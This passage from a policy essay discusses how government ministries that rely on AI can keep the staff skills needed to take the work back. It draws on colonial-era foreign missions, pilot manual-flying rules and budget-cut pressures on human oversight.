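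Jedlička's objection gives good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. It is less reassuring about administrative skill, because a protest movement can force a government to switch off an AI system without producing anyone who can do its work. That government might need only a few difficult years to train people, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of temporary setback from permanent disempowerment, in which people also lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. By that standard, a ministry that depends on AI has not permanently lost control if it can still change the arrangement.

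### The case for AI in a weak ministry

In a ministry with three accountants, AI may be the only way to get the accounts done. The case for using AI, like the case for foreign missions, is strongest where the work has stopped altogether. But AI could be available to a district office that no foreign expert would visit.

AI could also be a better teacher than an adviser on a short contract, who has little time to coach anyone. An AI tutor is cheap enough to coach every clerk for as long as it takes. But clerks have deadlines, and asking the AI for a finished report is quicker than learning to write one. A ministry would have to require clerks to learn, at least while they are trainees.

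*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes a modest version of this in Brazil's Federal District. The government's training school teaches officials to load their unit's rules into a commercial AI assistant, ask about a case without naming anyone, and take responsibility for the answer. The officials have to describe the legal problem themselves, which is useful practice, but they may get less practice at finding the relevant rule.

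Some skills may not be worth keeping. A finance ministry is no weaker because its clerks can't do long division, since calculators are easy to replace. If several suppliers could run its payroll and it held its own records and rules, the ministry might only need people who could state the rules, spot mistakes and change supplier. But the programmers who learned with AI fell furthest behind the others at finding errors, and a ministry can't leave that task to the system it is supposed to be checking.

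### Where foreign missions are a poor guide

Foreign officials usually took the senior posts and left routine work to nationals. AI is likely to take over the routine work instead, at least at first, and leave nationals in charge of work they have never done. When Europeans left newly independent African states, governments could promote experienced clerks to replace them. A ministry that had automated its clerks' work would have few experienced clerks to promote.

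An AI system can also disappear faster than a mission and be easier to replace. The Congo lost most of its European doctors over several weeks and could not find enough replacements. A ministry might lose its AI system in an hour but have another supplier's running within days, if it had kept its data in a usable form. Easy replacement makes a single failure less dangerous, but it does little to help a ministry that wants people to do the work.

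Countries that lost their foreign officials could also send people abroad to train, as the Congo did with its medical assistants. If most governments automated the same jobs, there might be few places where people still did them. AI systems could then be the only teachers. That would be acceptable if they taught well, but it would be a serious problem for a government that was taking the work back because it no longer trusted the AI systems.

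### Keeping the ability to take work back

Airlines have faced a milder version of this problem. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, because constant autopilot use could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. A ministry could likewise have its staff run one district's payroll without AI for a month each year.

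Occasional practice may not be enough. In the illustrative model of lost practice, with the same learning and forgetting rates as before, staff would have to do a third of the work to keep half their capacity. That would use up much of the saving. If good coaching doubled their learning rate, a sixth would be enough. These numbers are invented, but they are a reason for a ministry to choose the practice carefully and give staff unusual cases as well as easy ones.

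A cheaper method would be to have officials decide first and the AI system check their decisions, much as foreign controllers checked payments in Liberia. Officials would practise on real cases, and the ministry could record how often the system disagreed and which decision turned out to be right. The ministry would have to limit this to a sample of cases, because having officials decide every case would save very little labour.

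Staff could then take the work back in stages. They might run one district with the AI system checking their work, then without it, and take over a second district only if salaries still arrived on time and the error rate stayed low. The ministry would need to set aside posts and money for these staff from the beginning. Afghanistan's education ministry lost hundreds of donor-paid staff because it lacked official posts for them.

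Budget cuts make such plans difficult to keep. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, says his agency no longer has the resources to keep a person involved in AI tasks. He wants to give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously instead. That may limit the damage an agent can do, but it gives nobody practice at the agent's job. An official from US Customs and Border Protection at the same event still wanted people involved.
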